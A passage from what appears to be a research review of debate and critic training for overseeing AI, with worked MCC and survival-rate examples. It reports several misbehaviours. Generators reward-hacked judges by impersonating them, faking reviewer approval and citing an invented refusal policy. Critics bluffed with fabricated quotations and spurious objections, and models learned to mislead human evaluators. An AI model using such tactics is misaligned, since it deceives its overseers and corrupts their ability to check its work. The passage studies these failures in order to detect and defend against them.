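The DeepMind problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Kenton and colleagues trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The judge solved 66.7 percent of the test problems by itself. The generator began slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge, as a new model might overtake the older model that supervises it.

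The judge's only task was to decide whether the generator's final answer was right. To find out how well it did this over the course of training, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. Then

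MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. The following invented figures, for 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, show why the measure is useful here:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of training | 65 | 10 | 85% | 0.63 |
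| Fooled by the generator | 68 | 27 | 71% | 0.15 |
| Fooled by the critic | 20 | 1 | 49% | 0.28 |

The generator gains when the judge accepts too often, and the critic gains when the judge rejects too often. MCC falls in both cases. Much of the decline in the judge's performance in the second row does not show up in accuracy, because a judge that accepted everything would still be right 70 percent of the time.

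Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking. MCC fell steadily when the generator trained on the judge's score alone, but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

### How debate recovered 45 percent of the gap

For each method, Kenton and colleagues estimated the highest accuracy on the test problems at any point in training:

| Training signal | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
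|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

The critic added 2.11 points, and the answer key added 4.67. The share of the gap that debate recovered is therefore

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

The share is a ratio of two small differences, so it is sensitive to error. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures were exact, the share would be 23 percent. The researchers calculate a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they consider this overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

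Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. Accuracy declined as training continued without a critic, but levelled off and stayed there with one. Debate took longer to reach its peak. Only about half of each training batch went towards the generator's solutions, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

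The reward can stay steady while both players improve at the same pace, so the researchers paired generators with critics from slightly earlier or later in training. The critic improved against these opponents during roughly the first quarter of training, and the generator during the first 40 percent. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies. The result with the answer key shows that the generator still had room to improve, and the researchers do not know why it stopped.

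### Persuasion without a critic

The generator trained only on the judge's score impersonated the judge, took an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed.

One of the transcripts that Kenton and colleagues published is about a counting problem. During the day, a boss adds nine letters to the top of a pile, one at a time in numerical order, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, the secretary mentions having typed letter 8. The problem is to find how many different orders are possible for typing the remaining letters after lunch.

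The generator's solution counted only the cases where letter 9 arrives after lunch and the secretary types it first. Each of the first seven letters may or may not still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷, or 128, orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the correct total is 704.

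After its solution, the generator added imaginary reviews in which a critic called "Bob" checked each step and found no flaws, and the judge found the argument easy to follow. This run had no critic. The generator also predicted an "Easy win." The real judge repeated the argument, including the false assumption, and accepted the answer.

A trick like this can work on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they compared rewards on training and test problems. The difference was much larger for the generator trained with an answer key than for those trained with a judge, and it grew further when they used only a fifth of the training problems. Learning to please the judge therefore seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. A few problems on which the judge is easy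 to fool could then affect the generator's behaviour on many others.

### What the critic did

Late in training against a critic, the generator no longer showed these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

In one debate, the generator had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. It derived a lower limit for part of the expression and assumed that some set of numbers reaches it. The critic replied that none does, because a cubic equation that must have three real solutions has only one at that limit. The judge worked through the objection and ruled against the generator. The objection was easy to state but hard to find, because the generator's answer of about 15.86 was close to the true minimum of about 15.97.

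In another debate, the generator correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and the critic accused it of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge rechecked the algebra and dismissed the accusation. The critic also tended to point out steps that the generator really had skipped, which often worked, and to quibble about whether a problem involved real or complex numbers, which won some of the judge's votes but rarely a majority.

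The critic's instructions made little difference to this. Kenton and colleagues tried one prompt telling it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another telling it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did under either prompt, because conceding earned it less reward.

Rewards also overrode instructions to the generator. The researchers told it to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers, and at first it complied, sometimes mentioning the instruction in its visible answer. After further training it ignored the instruction and reached about its usual peak accuracy, both with and without a critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to unlearn than a deceptive habit from earlier training.

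### Why critiques had to be short

In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Language-model judges tend to favour longer arguments, and the critic had learned to exploit this. Kenton and colleagues report in their post on the work that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. The generator was losing whether its answers were right or wrong, so training no longer rewarded it for correct ones.

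The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted a penalty from the critic's reward for every word over the limit. They did not limit the length of the critic's private reasoning. Accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and it occasionally dominated the game.

The limit balanced the game but did not make the critic honest. The critic still wrote in capitals and claimed to have found catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will probably produce a critic that hacks the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players.

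A length limit also restricts honest critics. A critic can easily give one counterexample in 150 words, but may not have room to explain how two distant parts of a long proof conflict. The limit therefore weakens premise P2, that a critic can show the judge a flaw it has found. The researchers accept this drawback and suggest that stronger judges or different rules might make longer critiques safe.

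### Weaker judges and rebuttals

A judge that can solve most problems by itself may not need the debate. To test a judge that could not do this, Kenton and colleagues removed Flash Lite's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. They compared three arrangements: no critic, a critique, and a critique followed by a rebuttal from the generator.

The weakened judge did worst without a critic, better with a critique, and best with both a critique and a rebuttal. The generator's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the generator was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a single critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but declined at about the same rate, which suggests that an inaccurate judge can still be useful if it does not get worse during training.

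In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal made no difference. Elasky and colleagues, who did not train their debaters, also found no measurable benefit from rebuttals. A rebuttal may matter only when the judge is too weak to evaluate the critique alone.

The debates themselves were less encouraging. When the judge was weakened, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. This easily swayed the judge. When the generator could reply, it used capitals, bold type and accusations of its own, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal.

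The researchers also told the critic to make the weakened judge reach the wrong verdict. Training did not correct this behaviour, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The generator's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic, so a misleading critic does not always prevent the generator from improving.

### Two simpler methods that failed

Kenton and colleagues tried to help the judge in two other ways, without a critic.

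They first showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and asked which was better. The chosen solution earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0. They hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one beside it less convincing. Instead, the generator learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's choice depended on qualities other than correctness. Even when both solutions were wrong, one of them earned the full reward. The criterion of "no preferred revision" relies on the same kind of comparison, so it may be open to the same exploitation.

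They also made the generator write its solutions in short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary runs without a critic and eventually fell faster, so the shorter steps did not protect the judge. The researchers suspect that the format took capacity away from solving the problem, which would be something like a legibility tax.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong and convincing the judge

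The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in the main experiment. The critic might have been unable to recognise wrong answers, or have recognised them but failed to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by freezing the generator and training only the critic, this time with the answer key.

In one version, the critic earned a reward for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its argument, and its reward rose only slowly.

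The model could therefore learn to recognise wrong answers, but it could barely learn to make the judge agree. This is another form of the gap between P1 and P2. Saunders and colleagues had found that a model could not put all of its knowledge into critiques. Here, the judge may be part of the difficulty, because it may not change its first opinion or may be too inconsistent to give the critic a clear signal. The comparison between the two rewards is loose because they are on different scales and the second version also required the critic to defend right answers.

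In ordinary debate training, the critic never has to do this harder task. It is rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer, and learning to exaggerate objections may be easier than learning to make true and convincing ones.

### Higher accuracy with a worse judge

The Qwen experiment shows what can happen when a critic takes that route. Using the harder problems from MATH, the researchers compared training on the judge's score alone, training on an answer key, and two forms of debate training. In the shorter form, the critic had one turn after the generator's solution. The longer form added a reply from the generator and a second turn for the critic.

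With the small Llama model as judge, both forms of debate raised the generator's accuracy more than the judge alone did, but less than the answer key did. With Qwen as its own judge, the four methods gave similar results. Qwen could already classify the solutions almost perfectly when training began, so a critic could do little to improve its judgments.

The Llama judge's verdicts, however, worsened sharply in the longer debates after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger Qwen judge's verdicts also worsened, but more slowly and by less. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, often calling it incomplete or inadequate as a proof. These are spurious critiques, objections that sway the judge without identifying a real flaw.

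Accuracy kept rising because the training algorithm compared attempts with one another. It took eight attempts at each problem and reinforced those that scored above their average. Suppose four attempts are right and four are wrong, and the judge accepts 90 percent of right solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.6, and right solutions average 0.3 more than that. If spurious critiques reduce the acceptance rates to 30 and 10 percent, right solutions average only 0.1 more than the overall average. Training still favors right solutions, but the signal is weaker. If the judge rejects everything, the signal disappears, which is probably what happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

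The Qwen critic may have avoided that outcome because its speeches were also capped, at 768 tokens. This is several times DeepMind's cap, but it may have been tight enough to keep the critic from winning every time. The same limit applied to the models' private reasoning. Kenton and colleagues think the researchers imposed it because Qwen could already solve most of the problems, so only a handicap left room for improvement. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from a model learning to work within the token limit.

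The experiment is also small, with only one random seed for each result, and the researchers had spent more time refining the prompts for debate than those for training on the judge alone. They present the results as early signs that the method can work, not as a comparison between methods.

### The advantage of speaking last

The researchers blamed the spurious critiques on the rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection, never rewarded it for honesty, and always let it speak last.

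The generator cannot answer an accusation made in the critic's last speech, so the judge has to check it without help, and a weak judge may be unable to. In the longer debates, the Qwen critic exploited this by first agreeing that the solution seemed correct, which left the generator with nothing to rebut, and then attacking the solution in its last speech. Hubinger's myopia requirement in market making is meant to rule out this kind of delay.

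The critic also has the advantage of seeing the solution before it chooses its attack, whereas the generator has to prepare for every possible attack. Kenton and colleagues regard this as partly desirable because they want solutions convincing enough to survive any criticism, and a critic that moves second tests them more strictly. But the generator learns nothing from the stricter test if the critic can defeat any solution, even a correct one, just by arguing forcefully.

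The Qwen researchers proposed two possible remedies. One is to make both sides write their final statements at the same time, and the other is to penalise the critic heavily when the generator can show that an objection is spurious. They had not tested either, and did not know whether the changes would produce a robust game or only lead the critic to subtler tricks. DeepMind's rebuttal runs instead gave the generator the last word. This helped the weakened judge, but the generator then used the final speech for the same kind of rhetoric.

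### Selecting from a fixed pool

For each question, Arcadia Alignment proceeded as follows:

1. The generator wrote 50 solutions, and the critic wrote 50 critiques of each one. In the longer version, the generator also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. The judge read each exchange and gave a probability that the solution was correct.
3. For each solution, the researchers calculated the average score it would get if the critic drew m critiques at random and used the most damaging one.
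4. They then calculated how often each solution would win if the generator drew n solutions and submitted the one with the highest score from step 3.
5. Using the answer key, they worked out how likely the submitted solution was to be correct.

For example, suppose solution A scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 after three different critiques, and solution B scores 0.5 all three times. With m = 1, A averages 0.6 and beats B. With m = 3, the critic usually finds the critique that reduces A to 0.1, so A's average falls to 0.31 and B wins. This is an improvement if the damaging critique is sound, but if it is spurious, the critic has eliminated a good solution.

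The full version took about 52,500 model calls per question and cost about $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions. Arcadia chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes solved, but no more than 60 percent of the time. The results differed across the three domains.

On programs from LiveCodeBench, where a critic removed the reward hacking, adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further.

On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule for transforming coloured grids, selecting for the judge's approval alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further here too.

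The miniF2F task was to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Adding a critic helped, but adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy while making the judge accept more solutions. The generator's rebuttals apparently persuaded the judge to accept faulty proofs. The judge had to predict whether Lean would accept a proof but could not run Lean, which may have made a confident rebuttal hard to assess.

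A debate also uses more text than a single answer, and the extra text alone might improve the result. Arcadia tested this by letting the generator reason for as long as the longest debate before it answered, without a critic. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, but the extra reasoning did better on the Lean proofs. For tasks like these proofs, letting the generator reason for longer might work better than adding a critic.

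The pattern was similar with other generators and judges, and on a second set of 30 randomly chosen questions. Letting the judge reason before its verdict also changed little on the programming questions. The main change was higher accuracy without a critic.

### Whether the critic needs to learn

In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, adding a critic helped, but making the critic stronger by letting it choose the most damaging of ten critiques hardly changed the generator's accuracy in any domain. This suggests that a prompted critic would be enough without any training. Kenton and colleagues, in contrast, call it essential to train the critic together with the generator. In their preliminary runs, frozen critics gave results similar to or worse than having no critic.

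Neither result is strong. Kenton and colleagues report theirs in one sentence, which also covers runs that allowed draws, and they do not publish the accuracy curves. Arcadia describes its result as inconclusive. Heavier selection relies on fewer critiques from the pool, so the estimates become noisier where the critic should have the greatest effect. The average also combines opposite effects, since a stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, including the one about the star network, but did harm on another.

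The two experiments also tested a fixed critic under different conditions. Arcadia's generator never changed, so the critic faced only the kinds of mistake that an untrained model makes. In reinforcement learning, the generator adapts to its critic and can learn to make mistakes that this critic overlooks, as happened with the fixed critic in *RLAC*. The impersonation in DeepMind's runs was a trick learned on one question that spread to others. Arcadia acknowledges that its method cannot show how such tricks spread.

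Arcadia's fixed critic also had the advantage that each solution's score was averaged over 50 critiques, whereas a solution in DeepMind's training usually received only one. According to a follow-up comment on Arcadia's post, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a great deal. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programs when the generator could also reply. A fixed critic might therefore work much better in training if the judge read several of its critiques separately and the generator received the average score as its reward.

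Prompts may also matter. Arcadia forbade its critic to concede, but DeepMind's default prompt told the critic to confirm solutions in which it found no flaw, and before training the critic conceded often. A frozen critic with that prompt would keep endorsing wrong answers whose errors it missed. Training the critic may also have helped DeepMind's generator directly, because both roles share one set of weights and practice at finding errors may improve a model's own solutions. Kenton and colleagues mention the opposite possibility, that the two roles interfere with each other.

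The generator's ability to adapt seems the most likely reason for the disagreement, since *RLAC* provides separate evidence for it. If it is the main reason, a fixed critic may be good enough for choosing among a model's existing answers or for a short period of training, but not for a long one. *RLAC* also suggests that a fixed critic can be of some use in training, because the generator trained against one still improved slightly on programs, though a validator rejected false objections in that experiment.

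A direct test would train the same generator in separate runs against three critics: one frozen, one replaced periodically, and one that learns continuously. All three critics would need the same prompt and word limit, and none could share weights with the generator. Each solution would have to receive the same number of critiques. The Qwen researchers list a run with a fixed critic among the comparisons they most want to make.

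### Persuasion and opacity

The failures in these experiments were dishonest attempts to persuade the judge. The generator impersonated the judge, and critics exaggerated, bluffed and invented quotations. None of the three studies reports a generator that learned to hide errors in arguments too tangled for the critic to follow. For example, the mistake in the problem about the nine letters is obvious to anyone who asks when letter 9 might arrive.

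However, the studies were not designed to detect such arguments. All three measured whether the generator's output was correct, and the two on mathematics looked only at the final answer, so a right answer with muddled or invalid reasoning counted as a full success. Kenton and colleagues point out that this scoring also makes the judge's task harder. If the critic exposes a false step, the final answer may still be right, so the judge has to solve the problem independently instead of checking only the disputed step.

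The studies also did not measure whether people could follow the solutions, as Kirchner and colleagues did with timed reading tests. DeepMind instructed the generator to make its reasoning exceptionally legible, but based the reward on a language model's votes. That model could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, so it may often have reached the right verdict without following the solution.

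The stable MCC in DeepMind's debate runs is evidence that the generator did not increasingly win with wrong answers that neither the critic nor the judge could recognize as wrong. Such wins would have lowered MCC. Right answers could still have become harder to read without lowering it, as they did when Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover for correctness alone.

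## Telling quality from opacity after training

When training against a critic works as intended, the judge accepts fewer objections. It also accepts fewer if the generator's mistakes become harder to find, or if the critic raises fewer spurious objections to correct outputs. A developer who sees only the rate of accepted objections cannot tell which has happened.

### Two runs with the same reward

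The following invented figures compare 100 outputs from before training with 100 from after each of two separate training runs.

| | Before training | After run one | After run two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 60 | 85 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| Successful objections to wrong outputs | 30 | 11 | 12 |
| Successful objections to correct outputs | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Outputs that survive | 64 | 84 | 84 |
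| Detection rate on wrong outputs | 75% | 73% | 30% |
| Wrong outputs that survive | 10 | 4 | 28 |
| Share of survivors that are correct | 84% | 95% | 67% |

Both runs cut the number of accepted objections from 36 to 16, so the generator earns the same reward in each. After the first run, the generator makes fewer mistakes, and the critic still catches most of them. After the second, it makes as many mistakes as before but the critic catches far fewer, so passing the critic's review is weaker evidence of quality than it was before training.

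Let θ be the share of outputs that are correct, d the share of wrong outputs that draw a successful objection, and f the same share for correct outputs. The survival rate is

θ(1 − f) + (1 − θ)(1 − d).

The developer observes only the survival rate, which depends on three unknowns: accuracy, d and f. Measuring d and f once, before training, is not enough because training can change them. With the original values of d = 0.75 and f = 0.10, a survival rate of 84 percent implies an accuracy of 91 percent for both runs. This estimate is 6 percentage points too high for run one and 31 points too high for run two.

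Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an error of this kind with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. A judge's error rates may also differ between a generator's outputs before and after training.

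The detection rate can also fall without any output becoming harder to check. Suppose the generator learns to avoid 25 of the 30 mistakes that the critic could catch, and none of the 10 that it missed. Accuracy rises to 85 percent and the detection rate drops to 33 percent, but the critic still misses 10 wrong outputs, whereas in run two that number rises to 28. Small samples also make the detection rate uncertain. Catching 11 of 15 wrong outputs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48 to 89 percent, so a developer has to test more outputs as the generator improves.

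### Five tests and their gaps

Separating the two runs requires information from outside the training game. A developer can get it in several ways:

| Test | What the developer does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld answer key | Compares outputs with answers that played no part in training | Right answers with invalid or unreadable reasoning |
| Planted flaws | Inserts known errors into outputs from before and after training, and counts how many the critic finds | Errors unlike the planted ones |
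| Stronger critic | Has a critic that took no part in training examine the survivors | Errors that both critics overlook |
| Timed human checking | Gives people a fixed time to judge outputs whose correctness is known | What a reader with more time or better tools would find |
| Plainer rewriting | Has another model restate each output simply, then runs the critic again | Flaws that do not depend on the wording |

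An answer key makes it possible to measure both accuracy and the detection rate, which would immediately settle the invented example. It would not show whether correct solutions had become unreadable. Kirchner and colleagues detected that problem with their 45-second human checks.

Planted flaws are most informative when used to compare outputs from before and after training. If the critic finds fewer of them in the later outputs, the writing itself has become harder to check, regardless of who made the mistake. Sneaky provers could supply the flaws. The test also needs clean copies, because otherwise a critic that objects to everything would get a perfect score. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes such a design, with four versions of each scientific paper. One is clean, and the other three share 12 planted errors, ranging from subtle to blatant.

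Some flaws are hard for any critic to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a benchmark of 100 planted errors, every system struggled with omissions, and there were seven errors that none of them found. Overall marks can also fail to reflect flaws. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted seven errors in copies of one project, and only invented data lowered the graders' marks much. Removing an adjustment that the project's paper still reported using lowered the average mark only from 95 to 90 percent. Asking the critic to name the error is therefore a better test than asking it for a score.

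Detection rates for planted flaws may also overestimate how often flaws that a model produces by itself are detected. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that answers questions by querying a database and withholds low-confidence answers. Checks by a language-model judge led it to withhold 70 to 90 percent of answers with planted errors, but it withheld only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers the model produced by itself. The figure for planted errors is also inflated, because the system withheld at least a third of the same answers before anyone planted an error.

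Rewriting the outputs in plainer language can show how much of the problem comes from the wording. Suppose the critic succeeds against 12 of the 40 wrong outputs from run two before the rewrite and 26 after it, while still succeeding against 4 of the correct ones. The original wording then hid 14 flaws. The critic still misses another 14, perhaps because the argument itself is too tangled or because the critic lacks the knowledge to see the mistake.

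The rewriter may distort this test by repairing an error, leaving out the step that contains it, or adding a new one, much as Kim and Lee's translator left out an addition. Judges also react to changes that should not matter. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), harmless padding swayed even the stronger judges, and one of them changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A developer should therefore also rewrite outputs from before training, and compare how much rewriting changes detection before and after training.

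### Errors that people stopped catching

Human judgments need to be checked against known correct answers, because people's approval can rise while their judgment gets worse. The clearest demonstration is the 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which students became worse at spotting faulty code during a programming experiment. The study also included a reading comprehension experiment, in which a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two different reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and one that imitated the general preferences of chatbot users.

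Thirty-five people then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read closely in that time. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
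| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated false positives only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training, which rules out the explanation that the model had solved the easy problems and left only subtle errors. Evaluators also worked slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the result.

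On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

The study also gives reason to be cautious about results from planted flaws. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, had almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The same method did little better than guessing on the programs in this study.

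Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training setup. The reward models never received the passage, so they could not reward answers for being correct. The generator received only the beginning of the passage, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases was too little to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the generator gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

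They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the generator reason before answering. The generator's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance without falling, so the missing text may not explain the whole original result. They reran only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the human study. For the programming task, they noted that the training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

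The original researchers consider limited information realistic because human evaluators often cannot read everything. This is true of many judges, but it does not justify hiding the passage from the generator, which then could not learn the task. The human results still show that people can approve more outputs while detecting fewer of the errors, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect when the generator can do the task.

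A judge's access to information may matter more than its capability. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three judges of increasing capability on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where guessing scores 0.5.

Other evidence links approval with misleading language. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF greatly increased the share of a model's responses that received the top rating, to more than 80 percent. On a benchmark about selling products, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead. The study measured how often such language appeared but did not test whether it caused readers to miss more errors. More generally, penalising what a monitor detects can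 teach a model to conceal it.

### A judge that took no part in training

Most developers cannot afford many human checks, so they often ask a stronger model to grade the outputs instead. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. One model checked the answers against these criteria during training. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers, but its grades did not affect the reward.

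Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share of these credits that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

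Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate, a different problem that the panel missed when it used the same rubrics. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8 percent of medical prompts, but without them it preferred the original on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised errors. An outside critic therefore must be free to object on grounds that the training criterion left out.

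*Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that a growing gap between two judges' scores is good evidence of reward hacking, because a fixed bias in either judge cannot make one score rise while the other falls. Finding no gap is much weaker evidence against reward hacking, because the generator may have learned something that fools both judges.

This happened in an experiment reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge and used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which scored answers immediately while others reasoned first. They then used each small judge to train generators on general user requests, and had the gold judge grade the generators' answers.

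Generators trained with the non-reasoning judges got nearly perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from the gold judge fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores rose too, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. One of these generators, based on the small Llama 3.1 8B, scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with another model's. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2 percent and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4 percent.

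The generator got its high score by exploiting the judges rather than by writing well. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, cited an invented policy against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge accepted the policy as real and considered giving the answer the top mark. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against this strategy, but the judge still failed to notice it.

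The generator had persuaded the judges without making its outputs opaque. Two stronger models missed that there was no essay, but anyone who had asked for one would have noticed, even in a brief check.

The experiment also shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to its value in training. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, at 89.3 and 89.7 out of 100, but only the second led to a visible gap between the scores. The gap returned when the researchers trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge probably inherits its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one also works on the other. The gold judge and GPT-4.1 are both OpenAI models, which may have helped the trick work on both.

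### Tasks without an answer key

On open-ended tasks, a developer cannot check the stronger judge's verdicts against the truth, and has to hope that it makes different mistakes from the weaker one. However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. One consequence, described in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

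Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern in their two training judges. The weaker judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit for half-met requirements, for claims the answer only implied, and for text that was merely on topic. A stronger judge of this sort therefore makes fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds. The researchers do not rule out that their panel made them too.

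Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about three and a half. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a panel with even less independence, as its title indicates.

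Some signals do not need a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the generator write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubric requires. With the weak training judge, it stopped rising within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training judge's scores kept climbing. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop training. However, the researchers used the panel to validate the measure, and it cannot reveal anything that the rubric omits.

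Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find where judges err together. For a generator trained against a critic, the examples should come from the trained generator, since error rates from before training may no longer apply. The most useful are outputs that survived criticism. In the invented example, experts who spent days on each of 20 randomly chosen surviving outputs per run would find about one wrong output after run one and about seven after run two. This would distinguish the runs without a full answer key. It would fail if the experts could not find the surviving flaws either, as in an obfuscated argument, because they would then count the flawed outputs as correct.
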